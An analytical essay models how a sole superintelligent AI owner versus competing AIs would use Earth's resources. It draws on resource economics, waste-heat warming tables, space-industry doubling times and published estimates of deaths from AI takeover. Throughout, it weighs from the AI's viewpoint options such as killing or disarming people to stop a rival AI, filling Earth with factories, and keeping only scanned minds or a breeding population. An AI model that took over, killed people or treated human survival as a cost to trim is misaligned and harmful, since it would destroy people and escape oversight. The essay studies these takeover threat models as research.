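The economist Orris Herfindahl showed in 1967 that an owner with several deposits of the same resource should use up the cheapest before starting on the next. Suppose an AI needs one load of iron now and another in ten years. A nearby deposit costs 10 to mine, a distant one costs 50, and each holds one load. At 5% interest, mining the nearby deposit first costs about 41 in today's terms, and mining the distant one first costs about 56. If the AI's industry doubles every year, mining the distant deposit first costs five times as much as mining the nearby one first,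 because whatever the AI saves now will have grown a thousandfold by the time it needs the second load.

Murray Kemp and Ngo Van Long showed in 1980 that the rule can fail when an economy has no way to invest what it extracts. Such an economy may do better to work an expensive deposit early and keep a cheap one for later. In 1982, Tracy Lewis showed that the rule holds again if the economy can turn the resource into productive capital. An expanding AI industry would do that, so Kemp and Long's exception probably wouldn't apply to it. Economists have found other exceptions that might apply. If a cheap source can't supply everything the owner needs, the owner may use a more expensive one alongside it. Large set-up costs can also change the order, and the first factory on the Moon would have very large set-up costs.

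The energy needed to supply material from a deposit also depends on where the owner wants it. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules, while lifting it off the Moon takes less than 3. Lunar iron may therefore be easier to supply to a factory in orbit, although Earth's iron is still the easiest to supply to a factory in Ohio. Once an AI has a working industry in space, Earth becomes one of the harder places for that industry to get matter from. The argument that the nearest material is the easiest to use is therefore most convincing for the first few years.

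Running out of good ore wouldn't drive an AI off the planet during those years. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a technical series on the growth of automated economies, Binder models an automated economy that works around the clock and doubles in 10.6 months. If poorer ore meant that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed twenty times as much equipment for the same output, doubling would take 11.1 months. He expects the mines to need only two or three times as much over the first several doublings. Oil is scarcer, and building an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of what is left.

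### How much heat the surface can take

Industry eventually turns nearly all the energy it uses into heat. People now use about 2 × 10^13 watts, and Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much. If energy use doubled six times, the heat from industry would reach about 1% of the absorbed sunlight, and after twelve and a half doublings it would equal the absorbed sunlight.

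Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, worked out how warm an Earth-like planet gets when a civilization's energy use keeps growing. A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so for Earth their formula becomes

warming in °C = 288 × ((1 + q)^(1/4) − 1)

where q is industry's heat divided by the absorbed sunlight and 288 is Earth's average temperature in kelvins. The table applies the formula to the thresholds that Balbi and Lingam chose and counts the doublings from today's energy use.

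| Warming | Expected effect | Industry's heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7°C | Less warming than people have already caused | 1% | 6 |
| 6°C | Biodiversity may collapse worldwide | 9% | 9 |
| 12°C | Heat stress makes large parts of Earth uninhabitable for people | 18% | 10 |
| 42°C | The planet may start losing its water to space | 72% | 12 |
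| 54°C | Industry produces as much heat as Earth absorbs from the sun | 100% | 12.5 |

The first six doublings do little harm through heat, but the next four could end most human life outdoors. Only about one doubling separates a possible collapse of biodiversity from the 12°C threshold. If industry grew this way, people would have very little time between the first serious damage and the last.

The formula leaves out clouds, ocean currents and changes in the atmosphere, and it probably underestimates warming. When Balbi and Lingam checked it against climate simulations of heavily industrialized regions, the formula gave 0.36°C of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. Errors of this size hardly affect the number of doublings. Even if machines released a tenth as much heat, the industry would reach each threshold only 3.3 doublings later.

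### From doublings to years

If energy use keeps growing at the industrial era's rate of 2% a year, it will double every 35 years and reach the 12°C threshold in about 350 years. Full automation could make that time far shorter. Trammell and Korinek, who study economic growth under AI, conclude that machines able to replicate themselves would greatly raise the growth rate. Binder's estimates depend on how far an AI can improve on today's factories, and they roughly agree with one in Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025).

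Binder finds a doubling time of nine months to 1.2 years with current production methods, after some allowance for construction delays and worse mines. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets an AI rearrange production using only methods that exist now or were used in the past. The AI can leave out offices and canteens, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to older processes that need more labour and less equipment, since robots have made labour cheap. The doubling time then falls to four to eight months.

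Better technology could speed up the supply of energy much more. A power system has to produce as much energy as went into building it before it can supply the energy for a copy of itself. Today's solar panels take about a year to do this, largely because manufacturers make them to last for decades. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes thin panels that last one year. A system of these panels, with storage and a thousand kilometres of transmission lines, would produce the energy used to build it in about ten days. When Binder includes the panel factories and construction delays, the system could double every 16 days. He doesn't claim that a whole economy could grow this fast, because robots and computer chips need longer supply chains than panels do.

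| Doubling time | Basis | Heat reaches 1% of sunlight | 12°C of warming | Heat equals sunlight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 years | Growth in energy use since about 1800 | 210 years | 350 years | 440 years |
| 2 years | Automated economy without fossil fuels | 12 years | 20 years | 25 years |
| 1 year | Automated economy using current methods | 6 years | 10 years | 12.5 years |
| 6 months | Existing methods, rearranged for robots | 3 years | 5 years | 6 years |
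| 16 days | Limit set by advanced solar power alone | 3 months | 5 months | 6.5 months |

These times start once the economy is fully automated, and today's economy is far from that. In his newsletter article, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after human-level AI arrives and two more to double again. If every later doubling took a year, the 12°C threshold would come after about 14 years instead of ten. Robots are also scarce. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that about 16,000 humanoid robots were made in 2025 and that output is doubling every six months. Robot production as a whole doubles about every three years.

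The table rests on calculations of what is physically possible. The forum post introducing Moorhouse's (2026) podcast interview with Binder fairly criticizes such calculations for showing little about how likely this growth is. In comparing one owner with many, though, the most important question is whether such growth is possible. If an AI could make Earth unlivable in ten or twenty years, a sole owner's decision to delay that could affect people alive today.

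### Coal and farmland

Climate change from burning fossil fuels may harm people before waste heat does. An AI indifferent to the climate would have a reason to burn these fuels, because Binder's automated economy grows faster with them. It doubles in 10.5 months on the present mix of fuels and in 18.5 months on solar power and batteries at the prices he projects for 2030. Even if oil and gas fields needed five times as much equipment, an economy that kept using them would double in a little over 14 months. Coal would last much longer than oil.

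If fossil fuel emissions doubled every year from today's level, they would put about 13,600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide into the air in eight years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates about 0.45°C of warming for every thousand billion tonnes, so those emissions would add about 6°C, though the warming would lag some years behind them. Heat from the machines themselves wouldn't add as much until a year later. The 6°C estimate applies the panel's rate beyond the range for which scientists usually use it, but it suggests that Christiano was right to worry more about industrial byproducts than about a shell around the sun.

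Solar panels on the ground add much less heat than a reactor of the same output, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. The extra warming comes only from sunlight that the surface used to reflect. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, perfectly black panels would have to cover about 41% of the planet to warm it by 12°C, but land makes up only 29%. Power beamed down from orbit doesn't have this advantage over a reactor.

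A solar-powered industry would run out of land before it made the planet too hot. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that panels on all the world's land would supply 6 × 10^15 watts, about 300 times what people use now. Energy use would reach that level after a little over eight doublings. The panels and cables would also need more than three times the known copper resources, so the AI would have to use other metals or much poorer ore.

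An AI that doubled its solar panels every year would lose little time by leaving farmland until last. Crops cover roughly a tenth of all land, so if it built on everything else first, it would run out of room only about eight weeks earlier than if it used the fields too. But an indifferent owner that followed the cheapest-first rule might start with the fields, because they are flat, sunny, and near roads and power lines, which often makes them cheaper to build on than mountains or ice.

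### Taking a planet apart

Earth is a much worse first choice as a source of matter. The least energy needed to pull a planet apart against its own gravity is roughly

energy = 3 × G × M² / (5 × R)

where M is the planet's mass, R its radius and G the gravitational constant. The sun puts out about 3.8 × 10^26 watts in all directions.

| Body | Energy needed (joules) | Per kilogram (megajoules) | Time with the sun's whole output | Time with the sunlight Earth absorbs |
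| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth | 2.2 × 10^32 | 37 | 6.7 days | 58 million years |
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10^30 | 5.4 | 79 minutes | 470,000 years |
| The Moon | 1.2 × 10^29 | 1.7 | 5 minutes | 33,000 years |
| Ceres, the largest asteroid | 7.5 × 10^25 | 0.08 | 0.2 seconds | 20 years |

Lifting a kilogram of material out of Earth's gravity takes about seven times as much energy as lifting it out of Mercury's, and more than 400 times as much as lifting it out of Ceres's. An AI also couldn't disassemble Earth in any reasonable time with the power available at Earth's surface. It would first have to collect a sizeable share of the sun's output, using collectors built from material found elsewhere.

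In a 2013 paper on travel between galaxies, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg proposed that robots mine Mercury, launch the material into orbit around the sun and make it into solar collectors. The collectors would beam power back to the mines, so each batch of material would provide the power to mine a larger one. They estimated that Mercury would be gone in about 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four. They chose Mercury because it is close to the sun, is rich in metals and has weak gravity.

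The plan shows that an AI could build an enormous power supply without digging up Earth, but people might not have much time afterwards. An AI capturing 1% of the sun's output would have enough energy to take Earth apart in under two years. By then, the AI's use of the surface or the shade from its collectors would probably have killed anyone still living there.

### Near first, then far

In *Space races*, Sandberg gives an owner another reason to use nearby resources first. He compares two groups that want to reach a place 200 light years away. The first has 80% of the solar system's initial resources and spends them on a direct launch at 83% of the speed of light, arriving after 240 years. The second has less and can reach only 55% of the speed of light, so a direct journey would take more than 360 years. But if it first spreads to nearby stars and uses the resources there to launch a faster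 probe, it can arrive after 214 years, before the first group.

The second group gains so much because the volume of space it can search grows with the cube of the time it spends searching, so twice the time brings eight times the resources. If it gathers for less than seven years before switching, it can't overtake the other group, and if it gathers for more than 40, the other group's head start is too large. Sandberg adds that the first group made a mistake, since it could have claimed the nearby stars itself before going further.

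Even without a rival, an owner has a reason to build up its industry close to home, because gathering nearby resources first lets it reach distant galaxies sooner. This doesn't mean it needs Earth. "Near" in Sandberg's example means the neighbouring stars, and on that scale Mercury is as near as Earth. Extra resources also stop being useful once the probes are as fast as dust and radiation allow. Sandberg calculated that to send probes at the highest speed he considered, an owner would have to harvest a region with a radius only 464 times that of the region needed for probes at 87% of the speed of light. A single solar system can already supply the slower probes.

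The time needed to exploit resources matters more than their distance. Sandberg uses an estimate from his earlier work with Armstrong that it takes 40 years to put a newly reached system's resources to use. An owner gains little from going to nearby matter first if it can't exploit that matter quickly. Earth's main attraction is that its mines and factories are already running, and this advantage shrinks once factories elsewhere can copy themselves.

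### What leaving early would cost

The third premise of argument B is that an AI's growth would make Earth unlivable before its industry could do without the planet. By the arithmetic, a sole owner could move its growth to space before Earth became unlivable. It could let its industry on Earth double six times and then stop expanding there, when the industry's heat equaled 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. If it used solar power, the panels would cover about a fifth of the land. From then on, everything its factories made would go into building industry in space. It could instead continue on Earth for another six and a half doublings, until the heat equaled the absorbed sunlight, and then move out.

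Moving would be wasteful. Perhaps only a tenth of what the factories made would end up as working industry in space, after rockets, fuel and breakdowns had taken the rest. That would set the AI back by 3.3 doublings. But if the waste was the same whenever it moved, it would suffer this setback in either case. Leaving early then costs it time only to the extent that industry grows more slowly in space than on Earth:

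years lost = 6.5 × (doubling time in space − doubling time on Earth)

The next table assumes that industry on Earth doubles every year. The last column is for an AI that moves all its growth into space from the start, so the 6.5 in the formula becomes 12.5.

| Doubling time in space | Years lost by stopping after six doublings | Years lost by stopping now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0 | 0 |
| 18 months | 3.3 | 6.3 |
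| 2 years | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 years | 19.5 | 37.5 |

Christiano's estimate of a one-month delay requires industry to double almost as fast in space as on the ground. If doubling in space took two years, the delay would be closer to a decade. Even a decade's delay would lose a patient single dominant AI only about a billionth of the galaxies it could reach. An AI racing an equal rival would end up with about 1% of all industry instead of half if it fell 6.5 years behind. A single dominant AI could therefore put off using Earth much more easily than a competing AI could, if it had some reason to.

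Nobody knows how fast factories could double in space. A solar collector near Mercury's orbit receives about 9,100 watts per square metre continuously, while one on the ground on Earth averages less than 200. This could make growth faster there, in which case a sole owner would leave Earth early for its own benefit. But chip plants need very pure water and thousands of different materials, and the Moon is short of carbon and nitrogen. No one has yet built a factory that can copy itself without human help, even on Earth.

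Self-sufficient factories for space might also not be ready in time. With yearly doublings, an AI has six years of full automation to develop them, and with six-month doublings it has three. If they weren't ready by then, the AI would have to stop growing or keep filling Earth, and an AI indifferent to people would have no reason to stop for their sake. Faster growth on Earth therefore makes it more likely that Earth is used first, unless the AI can speed up space engineering just as much.

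The estimate is also too optimistic for people in one respect, because it counts heat as the only danger from the first six doublings. An industry 64 times as large as today's, run by an AI that took no care over pollution or water, could ruin the planet for people at much lower temperatures.

### Two AIs that merge and fill Earth anyway

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes an ending in which AIs stop competing and Earth still fills up first. Through what looks like a peace agreement between their countries, an American AI and a Chinese one agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1, that inherits goals from both. Consensus-1 is a sole owner because nobody is left to challenge it.

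In *AI 2027*, the AI's robot economy has begun to spread into areas where people live by 2030. For about three months the AI builds around them, covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then finds people too much of an obstacle and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Robots scan the brains of the dead and store copies for study or possible revival. The AI expands through the solar system afterwards.

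The order fits argument B. It also fits the easiest-first rule within Earth, since Consensus-1 uses thinly populated land before it removes people from the rest. By storing brain scans, Consensus-1 resembles the owner that keeps records in case people turn out to be useful. But the story only weakly supports the claim that ownership makes no difference. Consensus-1 takes over an industry that two competing countries built in a hurry, so it never has to choose where to begin. It also kills people because they are in its way, which happens only because it keeps expanding on the ground at full speed.

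A sole owner could have paused there. If its industry was doubling every year, it grew by about a fifth during the three months it spent building around people. It had no rival that would have gained from a longer wait, and the scenario doesn't explain why it needed the remaining land before turning to the rest of the solar system.

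## Reasons a sole owner might still hurry

A sole owner that expects to keep what it has loses almost nothing by waiting. But suppose it has a 0.1% chance each year of losing everything to a rebellion or a new rival. If a month's delay adds a month of that risk, the owner loses about 0.008% of everything on average, five million times what it loses to the expansion of space in a month.

Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, point out that such a risk works like a higher discount rate. If h is the yearly chance of losing an asset and r is the interest rate, an owner should multiply next year's payoff by

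(1 − h) / (1 + r)

A perfectly patient AI has an r of zero, but h still makes later payoffs worth less to it.

| Yearly chance of losing everything | Average loss from one more month of danger | Compared with a month's loss to the expansion of space |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.08% | 50 million times as much |
| 0.1% | 0.008% | 5 million times as much |
| 0.001% | 1 in 1.2 million | 50,000 times as much |
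| 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 60 billion | The same |

### When danger is a reason to hurry

The table applies only if waiting prolongs the danger. If the danger lasts until the owner finishes building its defences, and keeping Earth livable would delay them by a month, the owner bears the full loss in the table. But if the danger passes on a fixed date whatever the owner builds, covering the Sahara with factories this year does not improve the owner's chances.

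A permanent risk of losing its property gives the owner a different reason to hurry, because it can enjoy only what it consumes before the loss. If the risk is 0.1% a year, the owner has a 37% chance of keeping its property for a thousand years and practically no chance of keeping it for a hundred thousand. Like an owner that is impatient by nature, it would care most about what it could use soon, including Earth.

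A large risk gives the owner reason to hurry only if using Earth early would reduce that risk or bring in something valuable before the loss. Building can also increase a danger, in which case a worried owner should slow down.

### A second superintelligence

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people would be a danger to the AI because they have just built one superintelligence and could build another if nobody stopped them. Even if people alone were no match for the AI, a second superintelligence could be. He expects the AI to find killing people easier than securing all its infrastructure against whatever they build, or monitoring them while they try to evade detection.

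Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, replied in the comments that the AI could assign several superintelligent police to monitor each person. He thought supporting them would take few resources compared with keeping the person's body running, and they could also maintain people's habitat. Christiano estimated that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of people seriously inconveniencing it much lower than one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

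A human body uses about 100 watts. Policing eight billion people at ten times that power each would take 8 × 10^12 watts, or about a fiftieth of a trillionth of the sun's output. That supports Shulman and Christiano if the AI has already built collectors around the sun. An AI still confined to Earth would need about 40% as much energy as people use today to run the same police. If its energy supply doubled six times from today's level, the police would take only 0.6% of it.

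Training a superintelligence takes advanced chips and a lot of electricity, so an AI in its first years could take the easier option of seizing the data centres and chip plants and closely watching only the people who know how to use them.

An AI indifferent to people would still have no reason to accept even a small danger for their sake. If people kept under guard had a one-in-a-billion chance of taking everything from it, its expected loss would be 60 times what it loses to the expansion of space in a month. Christiano's figures are reassuring mainly if the AI cares slightly about people.

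If Soares is right, the AI has a reason to kill or disarm people quickly, but filling the planet with factories would be a slow way to do it. People could build a rival AI in the years before the surface became unlivable. A sole owner worried about this would kill or disarm them directly. It could then leave the forests standing for a century, though that delay would not help anyone it had already killed.

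Competing AIs would face the same danger from people, along with the risk that a rival would help those people. A sole owner can at least monitor everyone, whereas an AI that controls a quarter of the world can't easily monitor people in the other three quarters.

### Copies and subordinates

An owner running a planet's industry would probably need many subordinates, either copies of itself or AIs built for particular jobs, and some of them might turn against it. Gans (2017) argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* that this possibility could keep an AI from seeking power in the first place.

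The AI in Gans's model wants only to make paperclips. It starts with no power in an economy where the strong can take everything from the weak. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires an AI specialized in doing so. That specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI and would keep all the resources for itself. The paperclip AI foresees that it would end up making no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on. It does switch on research AIs, because they don't accumulate power and it can withhold resources from them.

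Gans argues that even if the paperclip AI gave the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it seized, the specialist would keep itself running. It could never be certain that it had gained enough power or that nobody would need it again, so it would go on using resources that could have become paperclips.

The argument fails if an AI can make itself more powerful while keeping its original goals, because it then doesn't need a separate specialist. Gans leaves open whether AIs could do this. Thompson, who modelled an AI that taxes people, assumed the AI was strong enough to control any sub-agents.

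A sole owner has already gained power, so it must have found a way around the problem that stops Gans's AI. But the problem could return as it expands. Suppose each subordinate has a one-in-a-million chance per year of rebelling successfully. With a thousand subordinates, the owner's risk is about 0.1% a year. If their number doubles every year for ten years, the yearly risk rises to 64%. The owner would do better to stop growing until it had made its subordinates more reliable. It could do that research on computers it already had, and the pause would give people more time.

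This example assumes that subordinates rebel independently. Exact copies would be more likely to fail together or not at all, so adding more of them might increase the risk very little. The owner would then have less reason to slow down on Earth. It might still hesitate to send copies to other stars, since correcting a copy a thousand light years away would take at least a thousand years.

An owner that expected its goals to change would have a reason to hurry. A government that expects to lose office may sell the country's oil while it can still decide how to spend the money. Likewise, an AI that feared it would stop wanting paperclips might make as many as possible now, starting with the metal on Earth. But an AI capable of running a planet could probably protect its goals, and doing so would usually be worth far more to it than a few early paperclips.

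### Expanding aliens

A sole owner of the solar system might still have rivals elsewhere. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson and colleagues try to estimate how far away those rivals are.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness" starts from the puzzle that humanity seems to have appeared early. If life has to pass n very difficult steps to reach our level, the chance that it has done so grows as time to the power n. The paper calculates that more than 99% of advanced life should therefore appear after today, unless n is less than three and no planet lasts more than 50 billion years. Its explanation is that "loud" civilizations spread through space, change how the regions they occupy look, and prevent new advanced life from appearing there, so a civilization like ours has to appear before they arrive.

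Hanson and colleagues estimate that loud civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume and that we could meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years. If so, even an AI with no rivals on Earth is competing with other civilizations, but over a very long timescale.

Suppose the AI has neighbours at the same distance in every direction, expanding as fast as it does. If it starts d years late, its neighbours use that time to move closer, and each frontier ends up nearer to the AI by half the distance it could have travelled in those d years. Ignoring the expansion of space, the share of its territory that it loses is roughly

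share lost = 3 × d / (2 × t)

where t is the number of years until the frontiers would otherwise have met. A month's delay loses it one part in 1.6 billion if t is 200 million years and one part in 16 billion if t is 2 billion. These losses are about 4 to 40 times as large as the loss to the expansion of space. An AI racing an equal rival on Earth would lose at least 20 million times as much by waiting the same month.

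The AI might also fear that the aliens would attack it. Even if it started a month late, though, it would still have nearly 200 million years to fill its territory and build defences. Using Earth's surface early would help only if it let the AI launch its probes sooner.

The estimate depends on a model of how often advanced life appears, and nobody has observed a loud civilization. Hanson and colleagues suggest looking for long circular arcs in the sky. There should be many if aliens expand more slowly than assumed in the estimate and change the look of their regions only subtly. Even if the estimate is badly wrong, aliens are unlikely to make a month's delay matter much. If the frontiers were going to meet in only two million years, the AI would lose one part in 16 million by waiting a month.

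### How insecure owners treat oil and forests

In 1975 Ngo Van Long showed that a company will extract a resource faster if it fears nationalization. Suppose a barrel of oil would sell for $50 this year or $55 next year, and the interest rate is 5%. Next year's sale is worth about $52 today, so the company waits. If there is a 10% chance that the government will take the oil first, waiting is worth only about $47, so the company sells now.

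The company gains by selling its oil only if the money will be safer than the oil. *Resource Extraction and the Threat of Possible Expropriation* (Konrad et al., 1994) finds that Long's result depends on owners having a safer place for their money, such as the Swiss bank accounts in its subtitle. If every investment is about equally risky, owners extract the resource at an efficient speed, although they consume more and save less.

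A sole owner that feared rebellion might hurry to launch interstellar probes, because a rebel on Earth would struggle to catch one that had already left at nearly the speed of light. This would endanger Earth if the quickest way to build the probes was to fill the surface with factories. The threat of rebellion wouldn't otherwise give the owner a reason to replace a forest with factories sooner, since a rebel could usually seize the factories too.

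Insecure ownership can also slow the use of a resource, as Bohn and Deacon found when they compared countries. They built an index of ownership security from countries' overall investment rates and political features, such as the type of government and how often revolutions and assassinations occurred. They compared this index with the use of forests and oil.

| Resource | What went with one standard deviation more security |
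| --- | --- |
| Forests in 71 countries, 1980 to 1985 | A five-year change in forest cover that was better by 2.3 percentage points |
| Oil drilling | 46% more wells a year |
| Oil production | 25% more output from the same reserves |

The forest result fits Long's argument. People can clear a forest with little equipment, and they have less reason to leave trees standing if someone else may get the wood. Selling oil requires expensive wells, pumps and pipelines, and investors don't buy this equipment if they expect to lose it. Once the equipment is in place, though, the owner has a reason to pump quickly before someone takes it. In Iran, Iraq and Oman, where security was low and changed often, producers pumped more oil relative to reserves when ownership was less secure. In the published version of the study, Deacon and Bohn (2000) still concluded that insecurity slows resource use in some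 circumstances.

The evidence has weaknesses. Security changed little within countries, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern. When Bohn and Deacon allowed for every fixed difference between countries, the index no longer had a statistically significant effect on oil. The effect on forests halved when they used a method that gives extreme cases less weight.

Making much use of Earth's surface is more like extracting oil than cutting down a forest, because an AI would need mines, power stations and solar panels. But oil equipment takes years to pay for itself. If it earns 15% a year and has a 10% chance of being seized, its expected return is only 3.5%, so an investor who can safely earn 5% elsewhere won't buy it. A factory that builds a copy of itself within a year is a much better investment. With the same 10% risk, the AI can expect to have 1.8 factories a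 year later for each one it has now. Consuming what it had would be better than building more only if the yearly risk exceeded 50%. The risk of seizure would therefore probably delay the transformation of Earth much less than it delays oil extraction.

### Before any AI has won

Until one AI wins control and becomes the sole owner, competition gives every AI still in the contest reasons to hurry. Christiano thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of involving billions of deaths, and two of his three main reasons concern this period. One is the race between AIs at war with each other. The other is that weaker AIs may kill a great many people while taking over, either by carrying out threats or because they have no other way to make sure people can't stop them.

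An AI with a star's worth of energy could easily supply the robots for Shulman's police, but an AI fighting an equal might need those robots at the front. Another commenter on Soares's essay thought AIs might well keep people alive if doing so took very few resources, but warned that anyone worried about people living today should perhaps be very worried about what happens "before the dust settles".

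How much of Earth is left for the winner depends on how long the contest lasts, and Soares expected a short one. One participant in the discussion, who expected AI to go from human-level to superintelligent in less than six months, put the chance of several competing groups at no more than 80%. If the contest ends before industry has doubled more than about six times, the winner could still stop the growth before waste heat did much damage, though weapons and pollution could have killed billions by then. After ten doublings, it would be too late for people in much of the world, even if the winner was willing to wait.

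The winner may also not know it has won. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that an equally strong rival is still building out of sight. If industry doubles every year, the winner would lose 1.4% of everything by pausing for a month if the rival exists, or 0.014% on average. That average loss is more than eight million times what it would lose to the expansion of space. Even if it put the chance of a rival at one in a million, the average loss would be over 800 times the loss to expansion.

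A hidden rival of equal strength is hard to imagine, because its factories would give off heat and need mines to supply them. A rival hiding as software on a few computers is easier to imagine, but it would have almost no industry and couldn't catch up in a month unless it grew far faster than the owner. The owner could also stop building factories while it kept searching for rivals. If it kept building until it was sure none remained, people would have to hope for a short search, because with industry doubling every year, a three-year search would leave eight times as much industry on Earth as on the day the AI won.

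## How much time a delay would give people on Earth

Argument A ends with the claim that a sole owner would give people enough extra time to matter. The value of that time depends partly on how old people are when the delay starts.

Consider a mother aged 40, her daughter aged 10, and a granddaughter who will be born in 20 years. Each would live to 80 if nothing interfered. Suppose that competing AIs would make Earth unlivable in ten years, which is roughly the time that yearly doublings imply, and that a single dominant AI would do so later.

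| Extra time under a sole owner | Mother | Daughter | Granddaughter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Dies at 50 | Dies at 20 | Never born |
| One month | Dies at 50 | Dies at 20 | Never born |
| 30 years | Lives to 80 | Dies at 50 | Dies at 20 |
| 50 years | Lives to 80 | Dies at 70 | Dies at 40 |
| 100 years | Lives to 80 | Lives to 80 | Lives to 80 |

A one-month delay hardly changes anything for this family. Across eight billion people it adds about 670 million years of life, but each person still dies at most a month later than competing AIs would have killed them. A thirty-year delay lets most people who are now middle-aged live out their lives, but not their children. After a century, nearly everyone alive today has died of something else, and the dominant AI kills their descendants. If the population hasn't changed, it kills as many people as competing AIs would have, but only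 after people have lived another 800 billion years in total.

A delay of any fixed length would not save humanity from extinction. Ben Millwood, commenting on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), pointed out that avoiding extinction now only postpones it unless the danger later becomes permanently low. Some people hope that settling other planets would make humanity that safe, but under a sole owner, people could do this only with the owner's permission.

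Even a short delay could save people permanently if the AI in control used it to move them into shelters. In a comment on his Redwood Research notes about deaths from AI takeover, Ryan Greenblatt described how this might work. The AI would expand at full speed until it could build the shelters, slow down as needed while it moved people in, and then finish expanding. People would survive, but Earth would become uninhabitable.

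An owner could also let everyone alive today live out their lives but prevent births, which would end the species in about a century. Or it could preserve the species by keeping a small breeding population and killing everyone else.

### When a delay ends

An owner that first uses the resources that take the least energy to extract will still reach Earth eventually if it keeps growing. Suppose it has kept its factories off Earth's surface and wants rock to build with in space. In its first year it mines 10^14 kilograms, roughly the weight of all the raw materials people extract in a year, and its demand doubles every year. It mines the asteroids first, then the Moon, Mercury, Mars and Venus, in order of how much energy it takes to lift a kilogram off each. Together they hold about 5.9 × 10^24 kilograms. The owner uses all of it in just under 36 years and then turns to Earth.

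If the dominant AI found ten times as much rock elsewhere, Earth would get only another 3.3 years, because the AI's demand keeps growing. If demand stayed at the first year's level, the same rock would last 59 billion years, far longer than the sun will. The length of the delay therefore depends mostly on when the AI stops growing. Once it has used up the rest of the solar system, Earth becomes more attractive to it because the nearest other star is more than four light years away.

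### When the owner renews it

The decision is different if the owner gives up no more each year to keep Earth than it did the year before. Suppose the owner waited a month at the start for people's sake and so lost about 170 billion stars to the expansion of space. Now that its probes have left, taking everything people have, even their sun, would gain it one star. An owner that gave up 170 billion stars for people is unlikely to kill them for one more, so it would probably keep sparing them every year.

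Greenblatt made a similar argument in the comments under Redwood Research's notes. He estimated that after a few decades, leaving people an entire star would take far less than 10^−20 of all galactic resources, a negligible loss for a patient AI that doesn't prefer resources close to Earth.

However, a dominant AI may lose its reason to wait even while waiting still means giving up very little. Suppose it leaves Earth alone only to study it. In the first year, it expects to learn things worth a thousand times what it would gain from using the planet, but this benefit halves every year as it runs out of discoveries. After ten years, it would gain more from using the planet than from studying it.

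An owner that chooses each year whether to keep delaying could also choose to stop in any year. One reader of the notes worried that an AI carrying out a long plan would have many chances to drop a slight preference for saving Earth. If the owner had a 1% chance of changing its mind each year, people would have a 37% chance of keeping Earth for a century and a 5% chance of keeping it for 300 years. With a 0.1% chance, those figures rise to 90% and 74%. A firm commitment made once would be safer for people than a decision the owner kept reconsidering, even if delaying required little sacrifice.

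### Shelters and scanned minds

An owner that wants people to survive doesn't have to leave them in charge of anything, and it could keep them indoors. If it worries that they might build a rival AI, it can take their computers and weapons and restrict where they go. It can also choose what to preserve. The next table adds figures to Redwood Research's ranking of the options, starting with the one that would lose the owner the most. The last column converts the estimated delays into losses at Ord's rate of one part in five billion a year.

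| What the owner keeps | Estimated delay to its expansion | Share of the reachable universe lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A habitable Earth | Less than three years, probably less than one | Less than 1 in 1.7 billion, probably less than 1 in 5 billion |
| Living people in shelters | Probably less than a month | Less than 1 in 60 billion |
| Scanned minds only | About two days | About 1 in a trillion |

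The two-day figure for scanned minds comes from a guess in the notes that scans might take about a trillionth of the AIs' resources. In the comments, Greenblatt was less sure of the gap, because the AI would have to round people up whether it scanned them or sheltered them.

These differences matter if the owner cares only slightly about people. An owner willing to give up one part in 20 billion of everything for them can delay for three months. If shelters take a month and keeping Earth habitable takes a year, it builds the shelters and ruins the planet. An owner willing to give up only one part in 500 billion can wait less than four days, which is enough time only for the scans.

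Readers disagreed with Greenblatt about how often an AI would bother to keep people's bodies alive. One thought a slightly kind AI, or one hoping to trade with aliens, would be more likely to store people digitally, since it could run them later or rebuild their surroundings for a buyer. Greenblatt replied that people who regard uploading as death have a natural claim not to be uploaded, and that respecting it would take few extra resources. Another reader said a paused upload is effectively dead. Greenblatt agreed if nobody ever restarts it, but he expected an AI with any motive to run a few uploads to do so, because it would take very few resources. A third reader said some religious believers might prefer an ordinary death to life as a digital copy traded to aliens.

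### Published estimates

Several people have estimated how many would die if AIs took over. These estimates are personal judgements, and there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill everyone, as Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). A team from the research organisation RAND, writing in Scientific American, doubted that such predictions helped policymakers much.

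In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of extinction if misaligned AIs (those that go badly against their developers' intentions) take over. He also expects about half of the people now alive to die in that case.

He started from his 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He thought there was a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for instance because of impatience or an uncoordinated race. He lowered this to 15% because the motive might be large, which leaves an 85% chance that the motive is enough. Multiplying the two 85% figures gives a 72% chance that people are mostly safe from industrial expansion, and he added a little for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. That left a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. AIs that want people dead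 add about four percentage points to the chance of extinction, and killing during the takeover adds about five.

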